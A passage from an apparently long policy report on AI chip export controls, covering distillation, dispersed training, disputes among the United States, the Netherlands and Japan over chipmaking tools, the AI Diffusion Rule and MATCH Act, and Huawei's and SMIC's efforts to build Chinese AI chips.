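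The published experiments fit the more modest view better. An early version of R1 went from 15.6 to 71 per cent on the AIME through reinforcement learning alone, with no examples from a stronger reasoning model. V3 needed less compute largely because of its design, which DeepSeek could not have copied from another model's answers. But V3's pre-training data may have included text written by American models, and outsiders cannot check. The experiments also provide little evidence about models released in 2026, when the alleged copying was much larger. A clearer test would be whether Chinese developers fall further behind once American companies block the accounts, although many other things would change at the same time.

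Chip controls cannot stop distillation, because the teacher model's owner runs the chips and sells the outputs. Those owners must detect it by checking who their customers are and what they ask the model, much as data-centre operators check who rents their machines. Controls still limit what a developer can do with the student model, since serving it to millions of users takes many chips.

### Training across dispersed sites

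An undeclared training run is easiest to detect if it has to happen in one enormous building. Engineers have been making it easier to split training across several sites. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, and the sites combine their results only occasionally, whereas the chips in a single cluster exchange results after every step. The sites exchange much less data this way, but their copies diverge between exchanges, which wastes some of the compute.

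The largest training runs of this kind over ordinary internet connections are still small. A group of volunteers and companies used this method to train Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model released in 2026, on about 1.1 trillion tokens. The run used roughly 5 × 10^23 FLOP, a twentieth of the European threshold and about 1/140 of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5. The gap to the largest models is wider if newer ones have used more compute than GPT-5.

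Large companies can connect their own data centres with fast private lines. Google trained the largest of its first Gemini models across several data centres in 2023, so a model trained at more than one site can still be at the frontier. Pilz and colleagues expect the practice to spread because of the amount of electricity needed. If the trends up to early 2025 continued, the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 would need 9 gigawatts, more than any existing industrial site uses. A company could avoid having to find that much power in one place by dividing the training run between sites.

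Spreading training across many sites does not change a developer's legal duties, because the thresholds count all operations, wherever they take place. But a regulator who suspects that a developer has failed to report will find many small sites much harder to locate than one huge data centre. Rahman concludes from simulations that a well-funded developer could evade proposed rules for registering large clusters by dispersing its training, though with growing losses in efficiency. To counter this, Rahman recommends tracking chips and the flow of money, and encouraging whistleblowers.

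## Disagreements among the exporting countries, 2023–2026

A government that wants to track AI chips, or keep them from a rival, depends on the other countries that help make them. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, partly with Dutch and Japanese machines, and two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the high-bandwidth memory. If the United States alone blocks sales of a chipmaking machine to China, a Japanese company may sell China a similar one, and the American company loses the order. Washington can persuade the other governments to adopt matching rules, or it can apply American law to their companies. It has tried both, and some of its closest partners have objected.

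### The Dutch and Japanese controls of 2023

The American rule of October 2022 restricted chipmaking equipment as well as chips, but foreign companies made many of the most important machines. The most contested are ASML's immersion lithography machines, which print circuit patterns by shining deep ultraviolet light through a thin layer of water. They are less advanced than ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, which the Dutch government has kept out of China. A factory can still make fairly advanced chips with immersion machines by exposing the same layer of the chip several times. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, uses them widely for its 7-nanometre chips, and China has no domestic equivalent for volume manufacturing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*.

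Russia could block any addition to the Wassenaar control list, so the United States, the Netherlands and Japan negotiated among themselves and reached an understanding in January 2023. Japan began requiring licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment that July, and the Netherlands began requiring them for ASML's newer immersion lithography machines in September. Dutch and Japanese law therefore still allowed these sales to Chinese chipmakers for nine to eleven months after the American rule of October 2022.

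The allied rules also covered less than the American ones. The Dutch government did not require licences for some older immersion models until September 2024, almost a year after Washington had claimed authority over sales of those models to advanced Chinese factories. The largest remaining difference is over servicing machines that Chinese factories already own. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that the American toolmakers KLA, Lam Research and Applied Materials may not service equipment in Chinese factories that make advanced chips, while ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron still may, even for machines they can no longer sell there. Chipmakers rely on the manufacturer for repairs, software updates and technical support, so a ban on new sales does little to reduce existing production while that servicing continues.

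The United States has relied less on agreement with Taiwan and South Korea. Its foreign direct product rules already covered AI chips made by TSMC, and in December 2024 it extended controls to high-bandwidth memory, most of which is South Korean. It exempted Japan and the Netherlands, but not Taiwan or South Korea, from parts of that month's rules on chipmaking equipment. In June 2025, Taiwan itself began requiring its exporters to get permission before supplying Huawei or SMIC.

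### The AI Diffusion Rule

In its last week in office, the Biden administration tried to settle in a single regulation how many AI chips almost every country could buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world. It took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies did not have to comply with most of it until 15 May. How easily a buyer could get chips depended on where it was and where its parent company had its headquarters:

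- *Partners.* Companies from the United States and 18 partners, including Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, could generally buy chips in those places without a licence if they certified that they would follow certain conditions.
- *Embargoed countries.* China, Russia and about 20 others, along with Macau, remained under the existing restrictions, with a presumption of refusal.
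- *Everyone else.* Buyers in the remaining countries could get licences until their country reached a cap.

The cap was 790 million TPP per country for 2025 to 2027 combined, the same for India as for Malta. An H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so the cap allowed about 49,900 of these chips. TrendForce reports a CSIS count of 49,901. A government that gave Washington security assurances could have its cap doubled.

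Because the cap limited total computing speed, a country that bought newer, faster chips could have fewer of them. Based on figures from Del Sozzo and colleagues, the B300 has a TPP of about 55,900, so the cap would have allowed about 14,000 of them. Whether it bought older or newer chips, the country would have had less than a tenth of the computing power that xAI alone had at the end of 2025.

However, any single buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or 1,700 H100s, without a licence, and CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* notes that these chips did not count towards the national cap. Thirty such buyers could together have received more in one year than the entire cap.

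Data-centre operators could also apply for trusted status, which required them to meet strict security standards. An operator from the partner group could then build almost anywhere outside the embargoed countries, but it could keep no more than 25 per cent of its AI computing power outside the partner group, and no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside the group. American operators also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. An American company that owned a million H100s could have put up to 70,000 of them in Malaysia. Operators from the middle group could apply for a separate status with its own limits, which rose every quarter until the start of 2027. BIS set these limits to keep the operators about a year behind the clusters needed for the most advanced models.

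| Buyer in a middle-group country | Limit (TPP) | Approximate H100s | Counted towards the national cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company using the small-order exemption | 26.9 million a year | 1,700 | No |
| All companies buying under ordinary licences, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 50,000 | Yes |
| The same companies, if their government gave assurances | 1.58 billion | 100,000 | Yes |
| One trusted local operator, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 | No |
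| One trusted local operator, 2027 | 5.064 billion | 320,000 | No |

Under the rule, a middle-group country could therefore have had many more than 50,000 chips, but only if American officials had approved the operators or foreign cloud companies had chosen to build there.

The rule also introduced the first American export control on model weights. It covered the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations. BIS argued that stolen weights are an even greater risk than diverted chips, because a thief can copy them and send them anywhere instantly. The control did not restrict foreign customers who only used a model over the internet, and American developers could still store their weights abroad if they met security conditions.

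### Objections from Europe and Nvidia

Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the partner group. The other 17, including Poland, Portugal and Austria, had the same cap as India, although they share a single market with Germany and France. A Polish company that moved operations to Germany would still have had to apply for a licence, though with a presumption of approval, because the licence exemption excluded buyers headquartered outside the partner group.

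On the day BIS released the rule, the European Commission said it was concerned that member states were treated differently. It argued that selling Europe chips without limits was in America's economic and security interest. Poland's government also protested. BIS had chosen its list of partners based on whether the government had taken steps to prevent diversion and whether local companies were likely to use AI in ways that served the common interests of the United States and its allies. Both criteria are reasonable, but the second leaves a lot to judgement.

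Nvidia called the rule misguided and argued that it would weaken American leadership by controlling technology that was already widely available. The company had an obvious interest in selling more chips, but a buyer who has reached a cap may well look for another supplier. Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* (2025) notes that American technology companies were divided. Anthropic supported the rule and even wanted to shrink its exemption for small orders, which smugglers might use.

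### Leakage through third countries

BIS defended worldwide licensing by pointing to reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through subsidiaries in countries to which chips could be exported without a licence. If a government restricts only the countries where it has already found diversion, buyers can move to the next one.

Later smuggling prosecutions give this argument considerable support. The alleged routes ran through Malaysia, Singapore and Indonesia, where an ordinary buyer needed no American licence before the Diffusion Rule. In November 2026 the Trump administration itself imposed licence requirements on all three, as well as on Thailand and Brazil, citing "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

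It is harder to say how much smuggling the Diffusion Rule would have stopped. The Southeast Asian buyer in the Supermicro case allegedly spent $2.5 billion, which would buy about 71,000 H100s at the price in the Earthmade case, assuming eight chips per server. That is well above one country's cap. Purchases on that scale would have needed licences or trusted status, so officials would have had a chance to ask who the customer was.

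The Earthmade order would have been easier to get through. Its 27 servers would have held 216 chips, or 3.4 million TPP, about an eighth of what one buyer could receive in a year without a licence. The exporter would have had to notify BIS of any shipment above 3.2 million TPP and obtain a certificate from the buyer, but smugglers who invent a customer could presumably forge the certificate. The rule would probably have hindered bulk smuggling much more than small orders, and bulk purchases account for most of the known volume.

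### Eighteen months without enforcement

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule, Issues Targeted Guidance* (2025) reports that the department's reasons included the burden on companies, the damage to American innovation, and tension with countries that the rule had relegated to "second-tier" status. The department promised a replacement, and BIS told its enforcement officials not to apply the rule in the meantime.

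BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, but the rule was not formally repealed until November 2026, as part of the new rule on remote access. The Diffusion Rule had extended the foreign direct product rule for AI chips from certain countries to the whole world, and that wording was still in the regulations in April 2026. A company that sold 5,000 H100s to a Malaysian customer without a licence before the repeal was relying on BIS's promise not to enforce a requirement that still existed.

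Companies also still faced older controls. The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) counts about 40 countries for which advanced chips still needed a licence before November 2026, and Chinese companies needed one wherever they were. Nobody outside the government knew what the promised replacement would require. The Commerce Department confirmed that it was preparing new rules on AI chips but denied reports that it would revive the Diffusion Rule, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*.

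Governments in the middle group were freed from the cap but lost the published terms for buying more chips. Under the Diffusion Rule, countries such as Poland and India could have known in advance how many chips they would be allowed and which assurances would double that number. After May 2025, they had to wait for the rule's replacement or negotiate with Washington on their own. They also had less reason to tighten their own controls, since no stated reward depended on it, although Malaysia introduced an export permit that July.

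Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled computing power tripled from 2024 to 2025, but the evidence is too weak to blame the increase on the decision not to enforce the rule. Some of the largest alleged shipments reached China in April and May 2025, around when compliance would have become mandatory, and the April restrictions on the H20 gave Chinese buyers another reason to turn to smugglers.

### The MATCH Act

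In April 2026 members of both parties in Congress introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, meant to bring Dutch and Japanese controls on chipmaking equipment up to the American standard. As introduced, it would have banned sales of immersion lithography machines and certain etching tools to anywhere in China, but an early amendment removed the etching tools. The bill also restricts sales and servicing at all the factories of five named Chinese companies: Huawei, SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026) reports that the bill's supporters want to stop these companies from buying equipment for an older factory and then moving it to a more advanced one.

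American officials would first have 150 days to negotiate matching rules with the allies. The Senate version allows up to 90 more days under certain conditions (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*). If the talks fail, the Commerce Department would have to impose the controls on foreign companies through the foreign direct product rules.

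The Dutch government has lobbied against the bill since at least June 2026, when ministers made their second trip to Washington in a short time. In November the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to", and the foreign minister said in Beijing that he was trying to stop the bill from passing. In early December the cabinet wrote to Congress, and Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill unnecessary given existing rules and agreements. Omroep Brabant's *Ook kabinet stuurt Amerikanen brandbrief over beperkingen ASML* reports that Jetten would not say whether he would use ASML's position as leverage, but ruled nothing out. Such a threat would be serious because American chipmakers also need ASML's machines.

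Other European governments have supported the Dutch. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", according to *US bid to extend China tech curbs comes at allies’ expense*, an account of Western news reports in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. He also said there was no leakage from Europe. Whether that is true depends on whether leakage includes servicing advanced machines in Chinese factories, which breaks no Dutch rule but which the bill's sponsors want to stop.

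The sponsors have since made some concessions. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that negotiators had softened the MATCH Act's ban on servicing, so that companies such as ASML could apply for American permission to service restricted machines. On 3 December 2026 the last committee chairman whose approval the sponsors needed agreed to include the Act in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. As of 5 December, Congress had not yet passed the defence bill. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but this may make little difference to the Act because the Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, is one of its sponsors.

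### What the disagreements cost

The best evidence that trade flows through gaps between national rules comes from chipmaking equipment. China still provided 29.1 per cent of ASML's sales in 2025, although the Dutch controls had begun in September 2023. Many of those sales were of machines that no government had restricted, so the figure does not measure how much trade a common rule would have stopped. Servicing provides a more specific example, because Dutch and Japanese engineers are allowed to maintain machines in factories that American engineers have to avoid. AI chips needed a licence for export to some countries but not to others, and the alleged smugglers in the largest cases used countries for which no licence was needed.

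Lost sales are harder to measure. American toolmakers compete with Tokyo Electron in etching and deposition, the steps that remove and add layers of material on a chip, so they lose business when it can serve a Chinese factory that they cannot. ASML has no American rival in lithography, so a Dutch ban on servicing its machines would not directly win back any American sales. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion of ASML's own sales are at risk, though ASML expects China's share of its sales to fall to about 20 per cent in 2026 in any case. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that the bill would speed up China's development of competing tools. This is plausible, but ASML has a commercial interest in saying so. There is even less evidence about chips. Nvidia's warning about the Diffusion Rule was never tested, because no buyer reached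 an enforced cap.

The harm from changing the rules is easier to see, because a large data centre can take years to plan and build. BIS published limits for three years in advance to give companies predictability, and a new administration abandoned them after four months. A Malaysian company that wanted 5,000 H100s needed no American licence in 2024. It would have needed one from 15 May 2025, but learned on 13 May that the requirement would not be enforced. From November 2026 it faced a licence requirement again. The Biden administration also gave the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix open-ended permission to send American tools to their factories in China, which the Trump administration withdrew in 2025 in favour of yearly approvals.

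The MATCH Act would make some of these changes less likely, because no president could loosen the controls it covers without Congress. Chipmakers could plan around such a law more easily than around a regulation. But officials would also find it harder to drop a control that had stopped working or was mainly helping Chinese toolmakers. The Dutch and Japanese governments would have no vote on whether to drop it.

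## China's own chips, 2023–2026

The dispute over Dutch and Japanese machines matters because China needs the machines to make its own AI chips. Building a domestic supply of something foreigners refuse to sell is called substitution. If China succeeds, the exporting countries will no longer be able to withhold anything it needs to make them.

China's attempt to make its own AI chips depends mainly on Huawei, the telecommunications company that designs the Ascend chips, and on SMIC, which manufactures them. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. Together, they will have less than 4 per cent of the computing power of the chips Nvidia produces that year.

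### The Ascend line

The specifications below come from Epoch AI and from Blablová and Rahman's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (2025).

| Chip | Release | Peak speed (H100 = 1) | Memory (GB) | Memory speed (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910B | 2022 | 0.38 | 64 | 1.6 |
| Ascend 910C | 2024 | 0.76 | 128 | 3.2 |
| Ascend 950PR | 2026 | 0.51 | 128 | 1.6 |
| Ascend 950DT | late 2026 | 0.51 | 144 | 4.0 |
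| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 1 | 80 | 3.35 |

Huawei's 910C performs worse in practice than its specifications suggest. DeepSeek's researchers found that it performed about 60 per cent as well as an H100, according to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* (Council on Foreign Relations, December 2025). The newer 950 chips are slower than the 910C. McGuire took this as a sign that Huawei was struggling to make powerful chips inside China.

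Nvidia's B300 is 6.75 times as fast as Huawei's 950DT at 4-bit calculations. If the 950DT costs $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, the B300 is about 3.4 times as fast per dollar. At that price, the two chips offer the same memory speed per dollar, and memory speed matters more than calculation speed for much inference work. But Inc. Russia reported in September 2026 that Huawei had raised the 950DT's price by 60 per cent because components were scarce.

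Huawei compensates for slow chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 Ascend chips, compared with 72 chips in Nvidia's standard rack, and a new system will link 8,192. In the larger system, chips that are far apart share connections that can become congested, so performance depends heavily on how well the software assigns related work to nearby chips.

The next generation, the Ascend 960, is due in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up*. Huawei plans to double performance with each generation. Nvidia's chips are improving too, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030.

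### Lithography and yield

SMIC has no extreme ultraviolet machines, so it relies on immersion lithography and repeated exposures. Its best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process that Nvidia is using for its newest chips. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) describes a teardown of a Huawei phone chip made with the same SMIC process. SMIC had packed the transistors more tightly than before, but the chip was still much less efficient than foreign ones.

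The repeated exposures also make defects more likely. Blablová and Rahman put SMIC's yield, the share of dies that work, at under 50 per cent for 7-nanometre chips in 2025, compared with 90 per cent at TSMC. For the more advanced 5-nanometre generation, Asia Society cites estimates that SMIC's process costs 40 to 50 per cent more than TSMC's and yields about a third as many good dies.

Large dies have the lowest yields, because a single defect can ruin a die. If defects fall at random, the yield, or share of dies that work, is e^(−D × A), where D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the die's area. If 70 per cent of phone dies measuring 137 square millimetres work, then at the same defect rate only 18 per cent of dies the size of the 910C's (665 square millimetres) would work, compared with 35 per cent for the 950's (about 400 square millimetres). A wafer also holds about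 two-thirds more of the 950's dies than the 910C's, so SMIC would get more than three times as many good ones from it. Huawei probably accepted a slower chip for this reason.

SMIC has obtained some foreign tools unlawfully. In February 2026 the American toolmaker Applied Materials agreed to pay a penalty of over $252 million for 56 unlicensed shipments to SMIC, worth about $126 million, according to Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026). Chinese toolmakers are also making progress. Global Times' *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* describes Chinese factories using lithography machines from Shanghai Micro Electronics. But the new model that Shanghai Micro Electronics showed in November was a dry machine, a less advanced type than the immersion machines SMIC needs for AI chips.

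Huawei's long-term plan is to stack one die on top of another, which reduces its need for finer lithography. It reports that a partly stacked phone chip fits 54 per cent more transistors in the same area, but its first stacked Ascend AI chip is not due until 2030. Large dies are much harder to stack, because both have to work and larger dies are more likely to have defects. Epoch AI notes that American export controls do not explicitly cover many of the tools for bonding dies together, so this route is more open to China than better lithography.

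### The dies that TSMC made

Many of Huawei's Ascend chips contain dies from Taiwan. In autumn 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B and found a die made by TSMC, which American rules barred from making such chips for Huawei. Claims Journal (2025) reports that TSMC then suspended shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese company that had ordered dies matching Huawei's. TSMC made over two million dies for Huawei's intermediaries according to Blablová and Rahman, and nearly three million according to McGuire. Each 910C needs two dies, so three million would be enough for at most 1.5 million chips. TSMC said it had complied with the law, but in 2025 it faced a possible penalty of more than $1 billion.

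Contract chipmakers, or foundries, had relied largely on what their customers told them. Under earlier American guidance, they were supposed to treat a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory as suspicious. But the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) acknowledged that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the performance limits. A customer could order a die that looked harmless and have another company package it into something more powerful. The customer's contract with the foundry might also forbid the foundry to inspect the design.

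In January 2025 the bureau began requiring foundries and packaging companies, by default, to get a licence before sending certain advanced chips anywhere in the world. They don't need one if a designer or packaging company that the bureau has approved vouches for the chip's performance. At first, designers based in Taiwan or certain partner countries could also vouch without approval if they had no Chinese parent company and supplied details for the foundry to report. Since 13 April 2026 these designers have also had to apply for approval, and they can vouch without it for only 180 days after applying.

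The rule stops Chinese designers from getting such a die simply by misdescribing it, but it came after Huawei had received its supply. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimated in September 2025 that Huawei's stock would last about nine more months.

### How memory limits the number of chips

SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to have enough capacity by then to replace the Taiwanese dies. It estimated that SMIC would produce 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025 and that Huawei needed no more than 20,000 to make millions of dies. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, still regard SMIC as an immediate constraint. Both views could be right, because Huawei is one of SMIC's most important customers and smaller designers may have to wait.

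For Huawei, memory is the tighter limit. Most Ascends need high-bandwidth memory, and in December 2024 the United States restricted its sale to China. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of it in the last months before the controls took effect. Epoch AI's assumptions make it possible to work out how many chips that stockpile could still support at the start of 2026:

1. Huawei received 80 per cent of the stacks, or 10.4 million.
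2. A 910C contains eight stacks and a 910B contains four. About a fifth of chips fail during packaging, so each finished 910C uses up ten stacks and each finished 910B uses up five.
3. By the end of 2025 Huawei had made about 610,000 910Cs and 300,000 910Bs with this memory. They used 6.1 million and 1.5 million stacks.
4. That left 2.8 million stacks, enough for 280,000 more 910Cs.

Another million dies from SMIC would not have raised that last number at all. Huawei had to find more memory or design chips that could use a different kind, and it did both. Epoch AI's central estimate for 2026 divides its production by the source of the memory:

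| Chip | Source of memory | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| 910C | The 2024 stockpile, stretched by memory smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 |

Huawei says the 950PR uses high-bandwidth memory of its own design, but Epoch AI infers from the chip's layout and low memory speed that the memory is closer to the kind used in phones and laptops. Huawei intends the chip for processing users' input, which depends less on memory speed.

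The estimate for Chinese high-bandwidth memory may be too high. Nearly all of it would have to come from CXMT, the country's largest maker of ordinary computer memory. The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* reported in October 2026 that only 20 to 30 per cent of CXMT's HBM3E, an advanced type of high-bandwidth memory, was usable, compared with about 70 per cent at SK Hynix. In tests, CXMT's HBM3E also performed more like the previous generation. The company expected to begin limited production by the end of the year. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* found in November that no Chinese company could yet make high-bandwidth memory in volume.

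SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to devote 20 times as many wafers to high-bandwidth memory at the end of 2028 as at the end of 2025. Even so, Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output would stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. If Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of the memory in 2028, at a cost of over $40 billion, its output would reach about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

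### Why estimates of Huawei's output differ

The US Commerce Department said in June 2025 that China would make 200,000 AI chips that year. People familiar with Huawei's plans expected 300,000 to 400,000 from Huawei alone. McGuire then modelled a deliberately extreme case of 800,000, which Epoch AI later adopted as its estimate. For 2026, McGuire's central estimate is one million and his high estimate is two million, while Epoch AI estimates 1.5 million.

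Forecasts differ partly because they count different things. SemiAnalysis thought Huawei could produce up to 1.5 million dies in 2025 but only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips, because it lacked memory. Forecasters also have to guess how much foreign memory Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled. Counting only chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory would reduce Epoch AI's figure for 2026 from 1.5 million to 240,000, and adding the 950PR would raise it to almost a million.

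Huawei's announcements fit the higher estimates better. In September 2026 the company said customers had installed more than 1,000 systems built from 910Cs. If each was a full CloudMatrix, together they contained at least 384,000 chips.

Huawei is far behind Nvidia whichever estimate is used. McGuire's high case puts Huawei's computing power in 2026 at about 4 per cent of Nvidia's, and the top of Epoch AI's range puts it at 6 per cent.

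### Training on Nvidia, running on Huawei

Developers also need software that divides work among chips and keeps them busy. Nvidia's system, CUDA, has been used and debugged for more than 15 years. Developers often describe Huawei's equivalent, CANN, as unstable and badly documented. Huawei has sent engineers to large customers to help them move their programs to CANN.

Few leading Chinese models have been trained on Chinese chips. In January 2024 iFlytek's Spark 3.5 was reportedly the first language model trained entirely on them, and the company's reasoning model Spark X1 followed a year later. Huawei has trained models on several thousand of its own Ascend chips. But Blablová and Rahman examined 130 Chinese language models released from 2017 to 2024 and found that over 90 per cent used Western hardware. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips with help from Huawei's engineers,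 but could not complete a run and went back to Nvidia chips.

Running models on Ascends has gone better than training on them. DeepSeek optimised V4, released in April 2026, for Huawei's chips and gave Huawei, but not Nvidia, early access to the model. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*, DeepSeek's own service runs on Ascends, and Alibaba and Tencent offered V4 on their clouds within hours of its release. DeepSeek also plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, half the number Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. As of September 2026, though, DeepSeek and other leading developers still used Nvidia chips for training.

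### Beijing turns Nvidia away

Chinese companies would buy more from Nvidia if their government let them. On 31 July 2025, soon after Washington agreed to allow H20 sales to China again, the Chinese internet regulator summoned Nvidia to answer claims that the chip could be tracked or shut off remotely. The regulator cited calls in the US Congress for location tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had any such feature. Officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20, and in October the Financial Times reported that customs officers were checking shipments at major ports for Nvidia chips.

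McGuire argued that China was almost certainly refusing the H20 to get something better. The United States approved the much faster H200 in December 2025, but Beijing restricted that too. The first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, arrived in August 2026 under individual import licences, and the companies had to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). By November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

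Together, those waiting chips have about two-thirds as much computing power as all the Ascends Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Chinese buyers clearly wanted them, since the price of an H200 server on the mainland had roughly tripled in a year. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping these chips to China. Nvidia gave no reason, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*.

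Beijing's instructions to companies look more like protection for Chinese chipmakers than a bid for a better offer, though it may still be holding out for one. Officials reportedly told developers that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training but should give priority to Chinese processors for inference. This lets in foreign chips for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, while reserving inference customers for Huawei, which can already compete in that market.

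### Did the controls backfire?

Critics say the controls created the competitor they were meant to prevent. Global Times' *US chip curb debate cannot stymie China's AI progress* argues that years of restrictions accelerated China's efforts to do without American technology. There is evidence for this. Nvidia had about 90 per cent of the Chinese market before the controls, and by May 2026 Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, put its share at zero. Huawei expects its revenue from AI chips to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026. SMIC made 90.8 per cent of its sales in China in the third quarter of 2026 and used 97.3 per cent of its capacity, according to The Standard's *SMIC Q3 net profit surges 123pc to US$428.4m*. James's (2026) *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* credits American sanctions with giving the company a captive market for AI chips.

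SMIC's results are weaker evidence than they appear, because it also makes ordinary chips for cars and consumer electronics, and demand for those is growing. Beijing also partly caused Nvidia's loss of market share. China's drive for self-sufficiency predates the controls, and Asia Society, which puts spending on it at hundreds of billions of dollars, argues that the controls forced Chinese companies to use inferior hardware at a critical time. When the developer Zhipu released a new model in December 2025, for instance, demand overwhelmed its servers, and it had to cap daily sign-ups for its coding product at a fifth of their previous level.

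The controls could have increased investment and still reduced China's computing power. A ban on foreign chips gives Huawei customers, while bans on tools and memory limit how many chips it can make for them. Huawei and three other Chinese chipmakers raised their prices by 20 to 50 per cent in 2026, so some of the extra demand has led to higher prices rather than more chips. If Washington had restricted chips but allowed sales of tools and memory, the case that the policy backfired would be much stronger.

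CSIS argues that compute should be the main measure of success, and by that measure the gap remains large. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese companies can use about 2.8 million of the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Chinese-made chips provide about 900,000 of the 2.8 million. More than a third is rented abroad, and the rest comes from legal imports and smuggled chips.

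Before the controls began, Nvidia earned 20 to 25 per cent of its revenue in China. If Chinese companies bought a fifth of the 23 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026, they would get 4.6 million. Huawei's total output that year, 880,000 H100-equivalents, is less than a fifth of that. On this rough calculation, Huawei would not come close to replacing the lost imports, even if it made every Ascend chip only because of the controls. Renting and smuggling make up some of the difference, and Beijing might have limited imports anyway.

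The calculation covers only one year, but the backfire argument is also about the future. Chinese developers who use Ascends find faults that Huawei can fix, much as Nvidia's customers helped improve CUDA. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* supports the controls but concedes they can at best slow Huawei and SMIC. By contrast, AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* contends that without the controls SMIC would be a close second to TSMC. That is possible, but better tools alone might not have been enough.

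To separate the effect of the controls from that of China's earlier policies, a researcher could compare AI chips with products that Beijing also subsidised but foreign governments did not restrict, such as simpler chips for cars and appliances. If the controls sped up substitution, investment and Chinese market share should have accelerated more in AI chips than in those products after October 2022. But ChatGPT's release the following month raised demand for AI chips everywhere. Google and Amazon have also put more money into their own chips without facing export controls, so the researcher would have to subtract the effect of rising demand. The comparison should also start before 2019, when the United States put Huawei on the Entity List and gave it a reason to look for Chinese suppliers.

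## Chip controls in bargaining between Washington and Beijing, 2025–2026

In 2025 and 2026, Beijing turned away Nvidia chips that Washington had only recently agreed to sell. The Trump administration stopped sales of the H20 to China in April 2025, agreed to allow them again in July and asked for a share of the revenue in August. In December it offered China the H200, which has more than six times the H20's total processing performance. Throughout this period it was negotiating with China over tariffs, soybeans and rare earths. A government can have a good security reason to loosen a control, for instance if the restricted chip has fallen far behind the best ones. But if officials change a control when the danger is the same, they are probably pursuing something other than security.

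### The H20, April to July 2025

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China. Five days later it said the requirement would last indefinitely. In *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, Nellis and Freifeld report that the government's reason was the risk that buyers would use the chips in a supercomputer. US rules had restricted chips for Chinese supercomputers since 2022.

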